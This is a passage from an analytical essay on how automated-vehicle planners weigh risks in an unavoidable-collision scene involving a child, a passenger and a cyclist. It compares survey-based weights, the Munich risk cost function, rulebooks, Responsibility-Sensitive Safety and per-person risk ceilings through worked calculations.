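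### Human rights as a tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair try to let public preferences inform policy without deciding it. They start from collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method developed by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane. As Hölzer describes it, researchers collect public preferences and discard those that come from bias or poor survey design. They then compare the rest with the moral theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. The better a policy fits both, the more support it has. Paulo and Kirchmair add that human rights should decide where the result is unclear.

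Paulo and Kirchmair's main example is age. The Moral Machine's participants strongly favoured the young, but 61.1% of Bigman and Gray's respondents would ignore age. Ethical theories conflict too, since Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian would put younger people first because they have more life ahead of them. Because neither public preferences nor ethical theories give a clear answer, Paulo and Kirchmair turn to the human right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, so the car should ignore the child's age.

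This is a sensible result, and the method avoids the crude mistake of treating a preference as right because it is popular. It is less clear how much the preferences affect the result. Hölzer complains that Paulo and Kirchmair barely explain how to balance the parts. In the reflective equilibrium that John Rawls described, people revise their principles and judgments in light of each other. Paulo and Kirchmair's method merely places the two side by side and adds them up.

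If 59% want to save the young, as the newer figures suggest, and utilitarians agree with them, someone has to decide whether this still counts as a tie. If it doesn't, the car should favour children, and human rights play no part in the decision. Paulo and Kirchmair could avoid this by letting human rights overrule any majority, as they seem to want when preferences violate those rights. But then the car would ignore age whatever the surveys found, so there would be no need to ask about it.

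Hölzer also doubts that human rights add an independent reason. The ban on discrimination resembles the Kantian objection to personal distinctions, so the same consideration may be counted twice, first as a theory and then as the tie-breaker. A defender of the child could also cite human rights against a strictly age-blind car, since the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes children's best interests a primary consideration in actions that concern them.

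The method helps least in choosing between the child and the passenger. The public only slightly prefers to spare pedestrians, and the theories differ on whether the company is more like a driver or a bystander. Both people have a right to life, and a ban on discrimination does not determine whether a car should brake or hit a van. This fits Hölzer's general point that human rights can rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose.

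### What a car can perceive

Even if a public preference should count, it is useless if the car cannot act on it. Hölzer points out that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, or always tell how many people are present. Detectors also miss children more often than adults, so a rule favouring children would be especially prone to failure.

This objection is strong against considering status and gender, which hardly anyone wants cars to do anyway. It is weaker against considering age, because sensors may improve, and even if cars could recognise every child, we would still have to decide whether they should favour children. It also counts against saving the greater number, the preference that held up best when Bigman and Gray added a third option. A car that can't detect a van's occupants can't distinguish an empty van from one carrying a family of four.

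A car can tell whether a person is inside or outside it, and whether a path stays in the lane, much more easily than it can detect personal traits. Bigman and Gray found that people are comfortable with decisions based on features of the situation. In their third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only such features to one that also considered personal traits. Yet in the Moral Machine, the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were the weakest of the nine measured. The public has been clearest about traits that a car can barely detect, and has given designers very little guidance on whether the car should brake towards the child or steer into the van.

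## Adding the risks together in one cost

Neither the duties nor the surveys settle what the car should do at the parked van, and the planner still has to choose. Engineers usually handle this with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a single number. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest number. If only the risk to people matters, the simplest version multiplies each person's risk by a weight and adds up the results:

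$$J(u) = \sum_i w_i\,R_i(u)$$

Here u is a trajectory, R_i(u) is the risk it creates for person i, and w_i is that person's weight. When every weight is 1, the cost is the total risk, which is 0.091 for braking in the lane (A), 0.046 for steering into the van (B) and 0.072 for steering into the cyclist's lane (C). The planner chooses B because it has the lowest cost.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every cost and leaves the choice unchanged. If the passenger's weight is 2 and everyone else's is 1, the planner will add up to 0.02 to the child's risk to reduce the passenger's by 0.01.

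### A weight for the passenger

A company that wants to protect its customers could raise the passenger's weight, w, and leave the others at 1. The three costs are then

$$A: 0.09 + 0.001w \qquad B: 0.01 + 0.036w \qquad C: 0.07 + 0.002w$$

B and C cost the same when 0.034w = 0.06, so w is about 1.8. C and A cost the same when 0.001w = 0.02, so w is 20.

| Passenger's weight | A: brake | B: van | C: cyclist's lane | Choice |
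|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.072 | B |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.082 | 0.074 | C |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.370 | 0.090 | C |
| 25 | 0.115 | 0.910 | 0.120 | A |

With these figures, the car brakes towards the child instead of hitting the van only if the passenger counts more than 20 times as much as anyone else, though this is probably what people imagine when they want a car to put its passenger first. At any weight between 1.8 and 20, the car steers at the cyclist. On the ethical knob of Contissa and colleagues, this range corresponds to settings from about 0.64 to 0.95. Giving the passenger more weight makes the planner accept more risk to other people, but it still puts that risk on whoever adds least to the total.

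A separate weight for uninvolved third parties could protect the cyclist. If the passenger's weight is 3, braking costs 0.093 and hitting the van costs 0.118. Steering into the cyclist's lane costs 0.076 if the cyclist's weight is 1, but 0.094 if it is 1.3, so the car brakes. The extra weight raises the cost of hitting the cyclist but doesn't rule it out. With five children in the road, the car would again steer into the cyclist's lane.

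The thresholds also move with the risk estimates. If the chance of hitting the cyclist were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the car would steer toward the cyclist once the passenger's weight passed 1.2. If it were 0.4, C would never have the lowest cost, and the car would switch from hitting the van directly to braking at a weight of about 2.3. If the owner had chosen a weight of 2, the car would hit the van at a probability of 0.4 but endanger the cyclist at 0.2, and the planner can hardly estimate that probability in the time available.

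### The four terms of the Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues think total risk alone is too crude, so their planner combines it with three other principles. After estimating the risks, the planner sorts the candidate trajectories by whether they are physically possible, free of collisions and below a ceiling on risk. It then calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available class and follows the one with the lowest cost.

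In ordinary driving, the cost also includes comfort and progress towards the destination, so the planner may accept a little more risk to arrive sooner. If no trajectory is acceptably safe, as in the street scene, only the risk part counts. In the version that Geisslinger gives in his dissertation, it is

$$J_{Risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

where n is the number of road users the car has detected. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M belong to principles, not to people, so nobody in this formula has priority by name.

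#### Average risk

The first term is the total risk divided by the number of road users:

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

The Munich team calls this the Bayes principle. It is the utilitarian part of the formula because it lets a benefit to one person outweigh a risk to another. The total risk to the child, the passenger and the cyclist is 0.030 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.024 for C. Dividing each total by three to get the average doesn't change the order.

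#### Equality

The second term is the average difference in risk between two people, taken over every possible pair:

$$J_E = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Under A, the risks are 0.09, 0.001 and 0, so the differences between them are 0.089, 0.09 and 0.001, which average 0.060. The same calculation gives 0.024 for B and 0.039 for C. The equality term therefore ranks the manoeuvres in the same order as the average does, and it is largest for braking because almost all the danger then falls on the child.

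The car estimates its own risk of colliding with every road user around it, but for each of them it estimates only the risk of a collision with the car. If it added up its own risks, it would appear to be the most endangered party on the road, and the equality term would shift risk onto other people. Geisslinger avoids this by comparing the risks of each possible collision separately.

#### Worst possible harm

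The third term takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer and ignores how likely it is:

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \geq 1$$

This is the maximin principle, which the team takes from the philosopher John Rawls and describes as priority for the worst-off. This term leaves out the probabilities, which are usually low, so it would tend to be much larger than the other two. Raising harm to a power γ above 1 shrinks it, because harm is at most 1.

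With γ at 1, the term is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for C. A and B have the same value because the worst outcome of both is that the car hits the child at 24 km/h. The chance of that is 90% if the car brakes and 10% if it steers into the van. This difference matters most to the child, but the term doesn't reflect it. The value for C is higher because the cyclist would suffer twice the harm.

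#### The three terms together

Adding the terms with equal weights gives these costs:

| Term | A: brake | B: van | C: cyclist's lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Equality | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| Worst harm, γ = 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Sum | 0.190 | 0.139 | 0.263 |

The planner still chooses the van, but it now ranks braking second and the cyclist's lane last, whereas total risk would put the cyclist's lane ahead of braking. The difference matters if the car reacts too late to reach the van. A planner that adds up risks then steers at the cyclist, while one using the Munich formula brakes.

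That is arguably the better result, but once γ is slightly above 2, the worst-harm term is small enough for C to rank above A. Whether the cyclist gets hit can thus depend on γ, which Geisslinger describes as an empirical factor that brings the worst-harm term into a similar range to the others.

The number of people nearby also affects the balance. If the car detects ten more pedestrians who are safe on the pavement, n rises from 3 to 13 and the average-risk term falls by more than three quarters, while the worst-harm term stays the same. Dividing by n was meant to make the costs independent of the number of road users, but when the extra people are in no danger, it makes worst harm count for more on a busy street than on a quiet one.

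#### The discount for responsibility

The last term reduces the weight of people who helped to create the danger:

$$J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i, \qquad 0 \leq r_i < 1$$

Here r_i is person i's share of responsibility. If r_i is 0.5, half of that person's risk is left out of the average. The moral case for this discount is disputed, but the Munich team also gives a practical argument for it, which is that pedestrians might step out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop.

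The planner assigns responsibility in three ways. It calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach, and holds anyone who collides outside that area responsible. It also always assigns motor vehicles a small share, because their mass and speed make the road more dangerous. Finally, it accounts for what each party could have done, so a driver who runs into the car ahead is responsible.

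In the street scene, the first rule would probably count against the child and the second against the passenger. The planner ignores age, so it can't make an exception for a five-year-old, who is unlikely to know about the discount and be deterred by it. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of r for each kind of violation to future research. If only average risk is counted, braking would have a lower cost than hitting the van when the child's r is above 0.56. If the equality term is included at equal weight, no permitted value of r would give braking the lower cost, because that term has no discount and weighs heavily against braking.

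The discount is also easy to get wrong. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Geisslinger and colleagues subtract w_B J_R without dividing it by n, which can make the planner favor harming a responsible person even when nobody benefits. They write that giving the discount the same weight as the average-risk term prevents this, but with three road users the average contains only a third of the child's risk, and an r of 0.5 subtracts half of it. Without the equality and worst-harm terms, braking then has a cost of 0.030 − 0.045 = −0.015, lower than either swerve, and hitting the child harder would lower the cost further. Geisslinger warns in his dissertation that such a term could make the car deliberately endanger the responsible person, and he fixes it by dividing by n. With that correction, the same comparison gives 0.0153 for braking and 0.0137 for swerving into the van, so the car steers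 into the van.

### Where the weights come from

The 2023 paper used equal weights as an example and left the real values to a social consensus. For his dissertation, Geisslinger ran an online survey to look for these values. Each of its nine questions offered two options, each with a collision probability and a level of harm for two people. Respondents judged as outside observers and did not know who the people were, an idea based on Rawls's veil of ignorance.

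Weights can be inferred from answers to questions like this one. Under the first option, one person has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other is safe. Under the second, the first person has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and the other has a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 under both options, so it doesn't favor either. The second option makes the gap between the two people's risks 0.4 smaller, but its worst harm is 0.4 greater. Anyone who picks the first option must give worst harm more weight than equality. Each further answer narrows the range of possible weights in the same way.

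Geisslinger had 247 respondents after excluding people who had answered a question in under two seconds. Their mean weights were 0.53 for average risk, 0.35 for worst harm and 0.12 for equality. For 81% of respondents, all nine answers were consistent with some weighting of these three principles. Random answers would be consistent only about 7% of the time.

The survey is a weak basis for a consensus, though. About 80% of the respondents were men, most lived in or came from Germany, and the largest age group was 20 to 30. Their individual weights varied widely, and Geisslinger concedes that an average is a compromise that some of them might not accept. The questions also measured harm with γ at 1. If the planner uses a higher γ, a weight of 0.35 no longer has the effect that the respondents' answers implied.

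With the survey weights and γ at 1, the planner makes the same choice in the street scene. The costs are 0.046 for the van, 0.058 for braking and 0.087 for the cyclist's lane. But because the weight for equality is small, the responsibility discount has more influence, and the car would brake if the child's r were above 0.87.

### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, with equal weights, against a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic situations in cities, on country roads and on motorways.

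The team compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since nearly all the others were close to zero. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The other two planners exposed the automated vehicle to similar risks, but the four-principle planner put people outside it at considerably lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. But in the simulated accidents, harm to people outside was similar under those two planners, which the team attributes to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

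Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm across all the simulated accidents. Since harm is the estimated probability of a serious injury, a total of 15 means roughly 15 serious injuries.

| Planner | Automated vehicle | Everyone outside it | Of these, pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
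| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the benefit comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut harm to people outside the car by 60% compared with the standard planner, because a car that avoids a crash to protect its occupants also protects the people outside it.

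Compared with planning selfishly, combining the principles increased harm to the automated vehicle's occupants by 0.51 and reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91, or 56%. This supports the team's claim that the planner shifts danger away from the most exposed people. But harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23. These two figures are the harm to everyone outside the automated vehicle minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

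The results do not show that adding equality and worst harm improves much on a plain sum of risks. A planner that minimised average risk alone did better than the combination for its own occupants, for people outside as a whole and in total. It was only 0.08 worse for pedestrians and cyclists. A planner that used only the worst-harm principle did almost as badly as one that ignored risk. These differences come from few accidents, and one additional serious crash could reverse the order of the three best planners.

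The simulation was also unlike ordinary traffic. Its designers made some scenarios critical on purpose, and the winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 competition solved only 36% and 50% of the scenarios. Other road users followed fixed paths whatever the automated vehicle did, so a car behind might drive into it without braking. The automated vehicle was therefore responsible for avoiding every collision, and the team had to leave out the responsibility term, which is the part of the formula most likely to count against the child and remains untested.

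Anyone can repeat the comparison with the team's open code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Typing "ethical", "ego" or "standard" after a command selects the planner. Running all 2,000 scenarios takes around 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. A passenger might not notice which planner the car was using. Geisslinger found that the selfish and combined planners' paths were hard to tell apart in any single scenario, although they led to different totals over many scenarios.

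### Principles that oppose each other

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich formula in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that the Munich team took some of the principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The worst-harm term takes Rawls's principle out of context. Rawls was choosing rules for the basic institutions of a society, and he imagined people who couldn't know how likely they were to end up in any position, so it makes some sense for them to ignore probabilities. But the planner has estimated that the child's chance of being hit is 90% under one manoeuvre and 10% under another, and the term ignores those estimates. Rawls's principle also concerns how well off people are over their whole lives, whereas the worst-harm term concerns a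 single possible injury.

Equality and average risk conflict in a more troubling way when a change endangers one person and benefits nobody. Suppose a second version of B kept the child's and the passenger's risks the same but also gave the cyclist a risk of 0.01, with a possible harm no greater than the child's. The equality term would fall by 0.0067, because the cyclist would no longer be so much safer than the others, and average risk would rise by only 0.0033. With equal weights, the planner would choose this version over the original. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The survey weights avoid the problem here, because with three people it arises only if equality has more than half the weight of average risk.

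Geisslinger's dissertation contains a defence of mixing the principles. He argues that each one alone gives unacceptable answers, and illustrates this with three choices between two options:

- Average risk alone would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm and leave the other safe, instead of giving each a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6, because the total is 0.5 instead of 0.6.
- Equality alone would inflict the greatest possible harm on both people for certain, instead of giving one of them a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1.
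- Worst harm alone would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the greatest harm for each, although the second option has the lower total risk.

He also cites a European Commission expert group that recommended shared ethical principles instead of a single one. He writes that philosophers look for consistent theories while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion.

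This fairly answers the complaint that the principles conflict, since one principle would be enough if they always agreed. But resolving the conflicts then depends on the weights, and the principles don't determine what those should be. The second example also suggests that equality matters little in itself, since hardly anyone would accept much greater harm to everyone to achieve it. In the first example, people may dislike the high risk to one person rather than the inequality, and a planner could limit that risk directly.

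Kirchmair and Paulo might be sympathetic to using a survey to find the weights, since their later book gives public preferences a role in policy, but they would presumably want a better sample than 247 volunteers.

### Egoistic, altruistic and collective planning

Tolksdorf and colleagues use a simpler formula and concentrate on whose risk goes into it. For every other road user o, their planner estimates two risks of a collision with the car: one from the car's perspective, R_car,o, and one from the other road user's, R_o,car. It adds these up over the next few moments t, with a factor γ_t that sets how much each moment counts, and averages over the N other road users:

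$$J_{ego} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o}\gamma_t R_{car,o}(t) \qquad J_{alt} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{o}\gamma_t R_{o,car}(t)$$

$$J_{col} = \frac{J_{ego} + J_{alt}}{2}$$

An egoistic planner minimises the first cost, an altruistic planner the second, and a collective planner the third. The weight w balances risk against keeping to the planned route and speed.

In the street scene, an egoistic planner would compare only the passenger's risks of 0.001, 0.036 and 0.002, and would brake towards the child. An altruistic planner would compare only the risks to others, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.07, and would hit the van even if the passenger were certain to die. A collective planner would also hit the van, because half the total risk is lowest there.

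The team tested the three planners on 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging lanes, and 65 recorded on the American motorway US 101. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two, so that other road users' uncertainty about the car could be low, moderate or high.

Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the automated vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different bases, so they can't be compared directly. An egoistic planner has already pushed the car's own cost down, so an 8% increase may be small in absolute terms. The costs are also sums of predicted risks over time, not counts of injuries.

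At a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two planners stopped and let that vehicle pass. Collective planning could also make the car bolder. At a merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other drivers could predict its movements well, but otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind both vehicles.

Altruistic planning had the highest total risk of the three because the total includes the car's own risk, which the altruistic planner was not designed to limit. The car faced much more risk than under collective planning, while other road users were not consistently much safer. A collision involves both parties, so once the car has taken the precautions that help others most, exposing it to more risk does little more to protect them.

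At the T-junctions, the altruistic car also travelled less far on average than the other two and came closer to the nearest road user. A likely reason is that it waited more often, while the simulated traffic kept to fixed paths and carried on towards it. Real drivers would usually brake for a car that had stopped to give way, so the altruistic planner might do better in real traffic.

Another reason for caution about the ranking is that the team scored all three planners by the collective risk cost, which the collective planner is designed to minimise, so its win is unsurprising. The size of its lead is more informative, and at high uncertainty the egoistic planner was close behind.

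An egoistic planner gives everyone outside the car a weight of zero, and an altruistic planner gives the passenger a weight of zero. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a method for scoring the trajectories an existing planner produces. The method gives adjustable weights to the priorities of everyone affected and adds a balance function that penalises leaving anyone out. This function would penalise both extremes, but it might not penalise a passenger weight of 2, which leaves nobody out and still sends the car towards the cyclist.

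## Ranking duties and capping risks

Extra weight on the cyclist's risk can't fully protect the cyclist, because saving enough children would outweigh it. A designer who wants to rule out that trade can use a hard constraint, a condition that a trajectory must meet regardless of its other merits. If the constraint forbids endangering an uninvolved third party, the planner discards steering into the cyclist's lane (C) before it compares anything else, however many children are at risk.

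### Which aims should be constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare cost functions to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and constraints to deontology, which holds people to rules. They would make avoiding collisions a constraint. Engineers could instead weight a collision a million times as heavily as a jerk of the steering wheel, but such weights make the calculation unstable and can lead to extreme or rapidly changing commands. They also obscure that nobody meant to trade collisions for smoother steering.

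Gerdes and Thornton would treat most traffic law as a cost, because human drivers do. They simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. When the lane markings were hard constraints, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, lengthening the blockage for everyone behind it. When crossing a marking only added a cost, the car could pass on the left or use the hard shoulder, and the constraint against collisions still kept it away from oncoming traffic.

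For collisions they propose three rules in the style of Asimov's laws:

1. The vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding this would break the first or second rule.

The car only has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it, not estimate injuries. In the street scene, the first rule favours option B, steering into the van, which carries a 0.1 chance of hitting the child and no chance of hitting the cyclist. None of the rules mentions the passenger. In Millar's tunnel problem, the wall is an "other object", so a car following the same rules would steer into it and kill the passenger.

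Sometimes no trajectory meets every constraint. Engineers call such a problem infeasible, and the car still has to do something. Gerdes and Thornton handle this with a slack variable s, which measures how far a trajectory breaks a constraint:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u) + M s \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(u) \le s, \quad s \ge 0$$

Here J is the ordinary cost, g(u) ≤ 0 is the original constraint and M is a large penalty. If M is large enough, s stays at 0 whenever some trajectory meets the constraint. In a dilemma, the planner picks the trajectory with the smallest penalty, and a larger M for pedestrians than for vehicles enforces the ranking. In these emergencies, the constraints therefore act as weights again, and a pedestrian's protection depends on the ratio between the two values of M.

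*Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) describes a controller that relaxes its constraints in order of priority when an unexpected disturbance makes it impossible to meet them all. The full calculation is slow, so a learned approximation replaces it on the road. In simulations, the controller continued to meet its strictest constraints. This works well when a minor constraint conflicts with an important one, but in the street scene the conflicting constraints all protect people, so someone would have to rank those people to set the priorities.

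### Ranking the people

A lexicographic ordering ranks aims the way a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The planner keeps the trajectories that do best on the highest aim, then keeps the best of those on the next aim, and so on. If S₀ contains all the trajectories and r_k(u) measures how badly trajectory u does on aim k, the set that remains after aim k is

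$$S_k = \{u \in S_{k-1} : r_k(u) = \min_{v \in S_{k-1}} r_k(v)\}$$

Wang, Huang and colleagues published a controller of this kind in 2020. As *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes it, the controller ranks road users by priority and, in that order, reduces the risk of hitting them. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, ranks obstacles by how serious a crash with them would be. It also separates obstacles the car can drive over from those it can't, which would help when a sheet of paper blows across the road.

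The order of the aims decides what happens in the street scene:

| Ranking | Left after the first aim | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger to uninvolved people, then the child, then the passenger | A and B | B |
| No new danger to uninvolved people, then the passenger, then the child | A and B | A |
| The passenger, then everyone else | A | A |

In the first two rankings, braking in the lane (A) and steering into the van (B) tie on the first aim, because neither endangers the cyclist. B is better for the child (0.01 against 0.09 for A), and A is better for the passenger (0.001 against 0.036 for B).

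A strict ranking ignores how much anyone gains or loses. Under the first ranking, the car would steer into the van even if this were certain to kill the passenger, because the child's risk would still be lower. The top aim, protecting uninvolved people, can produce equally extreme results. Suppose the van were out of reach, and the cyclist rode so close to the far kerb that steering around the child would give the cyclist a risk of only 0.0001. The car would still brake towards the child, adding 0.08 to her risk to avoid a risk of 0.0001 to the cyclist. Someone can believe that uninvolved people have a stronger claim to safety without believing that it is 800 times as strong.

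The third ranking has a different fault. A beats C by only 0.001, which is far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the passenger's risk from braking were 0.003 instead of 0.001, the car would steer towards the cyclist.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible ranking, developed for the cars of the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly an outcome breaks it. For example, a rule on speed can count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule on harm can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Since every outcome gets a score, none is ruled out, and the car can always look for the least bad one.

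A rulebook can place one rule above another, give them equal rank or leave them unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher rule on which x does better.

Suppose the cyclist's safety ranks above the child's and the passenger's, but those two are not ranked against each other. A and B both beat C, but neither beats the other. If the child and the passenger have equal rank instead, engineers may combine their risks in a weighted sum. The car then steers into the van until the passenger's weight passes about 2.3, and brakes above that. It never steers at the cyclist, whatever the passenger's weight, whereas with a plain weighted sum it did so at every weight between 1.8 and 20. Ranking the cyclist first therefore removes the worst side effect of favouring the passenger, and engineers can still use weights to balance the passenger's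 risk against the child's.

A car can't leave the child and the passenger unranked when it has to act, so nuTonomy's developers filled such gaps until the ranking was complete. If a regulator didn't rank the two, the manufacturer would have to decide. Censi and colleagues think regulation should set the priorities that involve safety and liability, after an informed public debate, and that manufacturers can settle the details. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, but the team estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

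The right order may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving systems against ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above keeping to its side of the road. If the order can change, a regulator has to approve the conditions for changing it as well as the order itself.

A ranking can also serve the company more than the people on the road. Censi and colleagues tested their planner with two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 34 km/h (9.5 m/s), and the team limited its braking so that it couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority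 over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

That seems fair between two vehicles. In the street scene, if the child counted as the cause of the danger, the same ranking would make the car brake towards her rather than swerve into the empty parked van. Hitting the van would be the car's fault, so avoiding damage to it would come before avoiding injury to the child. A firm trying to limit its liability would probably choose the same priority.

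### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, uses responsibility more systematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car on a busy motorway can guarantee that nobody will hit it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they turn five common-sense rules into mathematics:

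- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- do not insist on your right of way;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum safe distance behind another vehicle is

$$d_{min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right]_+$$

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles. The formula assumes that the rear vehicle accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front vehicle brakes no harder than b_max. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

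Suppose both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, ρ is 0.2 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 8 m/s² and b_max is 9 m/s². The safe distance is then 4.9 metres. If the front vehicle could stop instantly, the safe distance would be 15.6 metres, so assuming that it brakes at no more than 9 m/s² cuts the distance by more than two thirds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values, because overcautious ones would block traffic and bold ones would allow crashes.

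*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, in which every step of a proof follows strict logical rules, to the distances between cars driving in the same and opposite directions. It proves that no collisions occur if all cars keep to the assumptions and respond correctly when a distance becomes too short.

RSS adjusts the values for pedestrians. If the child is treated as standing still in the car's direction of travel, the safe distance is at least 15.6 metres, and she appears 12 metres away. The situation is dangerous as soon as the car detects her, so it has to brake. It must also make an evasive manoeuvre if one is available that avoids a collision and respects its duties to all other road users. Hitting the van fails the first condition, and steering in front of the cyclist fails the second. The car therefore brakes in its lane (A), and would do so even if the child were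 certain to die and hitting the van would only break a headlight.

Who is responsible depends on the street. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars have to be ready for them. Where a pavement runs beside a faster road, a car may assume that people will stay on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also discuss a child hidden behind a parked car, where being careful means slowing down before anyone is in sight. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is most useful at that stage. Once a collision is unavoidable, RSS can be used to assign blame but not to compare injuries.

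### Putting a ceiling on each person's risk

A ceiling protects individuals differently, by limiting how much risk the car may impose on any one of them. If the limit is 0.05 per person, braking is out because the child's risk is 0.09, and steering into the cyclist's lane is out because the cyclist's is 0.06. Only the van is left. Other limits give other results:

| Ceiling per person | Permitted manoeuvres |
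|---|---|
| Below 0.036 | None |
| From 0.036 to just below 0.06 | B |
| From 0.06 to just below 0.09 | B and C |
| 0.09 or more | A, B and C |

A ceiling on each person's risk doesn't limit how many people are put at risk. With a limit of 0.05, a manoeuvre that gave five children a risk of 0.04 each would pass, although the risks add up to 0.20, while one that gave a single child a risk of 0.06 would fail.

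The Munich planner includes a ceiling, the maximum acceptable risk, above which it uses a trajectory only if nothing better is available. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate it with a car behind some cyclists. If overtaking would exceed the ceiling, the car stays behind them, however much time it loses. For the automated vehicle itself, the planner combines the risks of separate collisions:

$$R = 1 - \prod_j (1 - R_j)$$

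Two risks of 0.03 each combine to 0.059, so a path could exceed a limit of 0.05 even though neither risk does alone. For other people, the planner has only one risk to consider, that of a collision with the car.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of the ceiling to society. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand much more safety from automated vehicles. A limit of 0.05 leaves only one of the three manoeuvres in the street scene, but in everyday traffic it would allow a one-in-twenty chance of serious injury each time the car overtook a cyclist. Even 0.005, or one in 200, is far too high for overtaking a cyclist, and it rules out all three manoeuvres. With any ceiling low enough for ordinary driving, the car will therefore have to use the fallback in an emergency like this one.

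The Munich planner compares costs only within the best available class of trajectories, so its choice depends on how it has sorted them. If A, B and C are all in the same class, its risk formula with equal weights chooses the van. But they might be in different classes, because braking and steering into the van both involve a planned collision, while steering into the cyclist's lane will probably miss the cyclist. If the planner checks for collisions only against each person's most likely path, C counts as collision-free and is in a better class than the other two, even though it exceeds the ceiling. The car would then steer into the cyclist's lane without comparing the cost of that with the cost of hitting the van.

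Other fallbacks are easy to specify. Minimising the highest risk to any one person gives B, and braking in the lane by default gives A. The choice of fallback matters more to the people in the street than the exact risk ceiling does.

### When a small difference should not count

Rankings of risks need some tolerance, similar to a ceiling, because two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Without it, the highest-ranked aim would decide nearly every choice.

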